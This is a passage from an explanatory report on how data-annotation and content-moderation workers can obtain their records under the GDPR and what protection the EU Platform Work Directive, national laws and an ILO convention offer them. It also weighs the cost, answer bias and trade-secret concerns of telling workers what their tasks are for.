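Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied instead of the GDPR, then sent at least some documents when the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Teleperformance used an online form that did not let people request access and a portable copy in the same request, and it replied from a no-reply address. One worker got a link that didn't work. Another link led to payslips, but two former employees no longer had their passwords, and the third could see the payslips but not download them.

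Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or an appointment letter, but the fifth never got a contract. The two from Sama also received their confidentiality agreements, but one was missing its second page, which contained eight of the 17 clauses.

The documents confirmed several complaints workers had made in interviews. One moderator's title was "Swahili customer service representative", and the company had said orally that the job would involve only translation. The Teleperformance contracts let managers demand extra hours. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly salary for reaching targets that the contracts did not specify. One Sama worker's annual review recorded a performance rating of zero and a pay rise. Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and lasted five years after a worker left, which could discourage people from telling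 a union about their hours.

Tighanimine and her colleagues call this a proof of concept. Five people with expert help can show that the method sometimes works, but a moderator acting alone would probably have given up at the broken link. The legal basis is also less certain than the study suggests. The study states that the GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live. But for a company with an EU office, the regulation's test is whether the processing takes place in the context of that office's activities, and the companies' partial replies do not settle whether it does.

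Records may also be deleted before a worker asks for them. Teleperformance told one worker that it had deleted appraisals, attendance records and training records, which it kept for only 12 or 20 months after an employee left. Workers are therefore most likely to get these records if they ask while still employed, but that is also when a short contract makes asking most risky. The right covers only personal data, so an annotator could use it to ask for their own accuracy rate, but probably not for the client's name, the purpose of the labels or the answer key.

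### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and allows only a human to suspend or dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). According to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026), workers can also contest significant decisions and have a human review them.

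The most useful rule for data workers may be the one on refused payment. The platform must give written reasons when an automated system makes or supports a decision not to pay for finished work, and it must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. This would naturally cover software that withholds payment from anyone whose answer differs from the majority's. It is less clear whether the rule covers a requester who reads an answer and rejects it by hand, because it concerns automated decisions and places the duties on the platform.

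The directive covers work done in the EU, whether online or in person and wherever the platform is based. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. It also presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. But it applies only to companies that organise work through automated monitoring or decision-making. An annotation firm whose managers hand out images and check them in person would probably fall outside it.

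Human review could prevent many mistaken deactivations. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of them. The survey was not about data work, but some data platforms also use algorithms to suspend workers.

Few Europeans can use the new rights yet. Governments had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by December 1. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published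 a draft.

The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so workers in the other 23 countries generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private platform until national law implements it. The EU's highest court can fine governments that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers, but the money does not go to the workers. In the meantime, regulators can sometimes act under existing law. In August 2026, before the deadline had passed, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

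National laws will also have to deal with intermediaries. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has asked the government for a draft law and suggested making food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour there. Data work has the same problem when one company sets the rules and another signs the contracts, but a German ban would not cover a supplier's staff in Nairobi.

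### Beyond the EU

The two European laws differ in whom they cover outside the EU. Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptian data workers who used Microworkers and Clickworker, a German company. The Platform Work Directive does not protect an Egyptian who labels images for Clickworker in Cairo, because the work takes place outside the EU. The GDPR may well entitle the same person to their records, because the company that holds them is in Germany. Egypt's 2025 labour law does not address Egyptians who work for foreign platforms, and has no rules on how platforms pay or on management by algorithm.

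An international treaty could close part of this gap. In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, which Simet and Bacciarelli were urging governments to do in December. If Kenya or Egypt ratified it, workers there could claim protection from their own government, without having to look for a European office. The country would still need inspectors or courts to enforce its law, and a client could still move the work to a country that had not ratified the convention.

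### Cost, biased answers and trade secrets

Requesters can reasonably object that all this takes time. If the flood team rejected 2% of its 18,000 labels and spent a minute explaining each decision, it would need six hours. It could save most of that time by writing one explanation for each rule that workers had misunderstood. Higher pay is a larger expense, since 15 cents a label is 80% more than the team's first offer. A company that skips the trial can undercut one that runs it, which is the best argument for binding every requester by rules instead of relying on voluntary principles.

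Knowing the purpose can also change people's answers. Workers who know that the flood labels will guide rescuers may mark doubtful posts as requests, because a missed one could leave somebody on a roof. The team could tell a random half of the workers the purpose and compare the results. If the informed group marked 24% of posts and the other group 20%, the team would have to decide which rate it wanted, and a rescue service might well prefer the higher one. In a study of spontaneous reactions to insults, the researchers might have good reason to explain their hypothesis only afterwards. They could still warn people about the insults first without revealing what they expect to find.

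Trade secrets are harder to deal with, but disclosing pay, scoring rules or a worker's own contract would rarely help a competitor. The GDPR allows for trade secrets in access requests, but its preamble says they should not lead to a refusal of all information. A client can often describe its purpose without revealing a product. The Spanish company with the photographs of damaged cars could have told Ali's team whether the labels were for insurance or car rental, and kept its list of categories confidential.

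Some clients, however, want to keep even a project's general purpose secret. A company that wants desert footpaths labelled for a border agency may expect many workers to refuse if they know the purpose, and those workers gain little from learning it after they have finished. A platform could let the client withhold its name but require it to mark the task as military or law-enforcement work. Prolific already asks requesters to declare disturbing content when they set up a task, so this would add only one question to the form.
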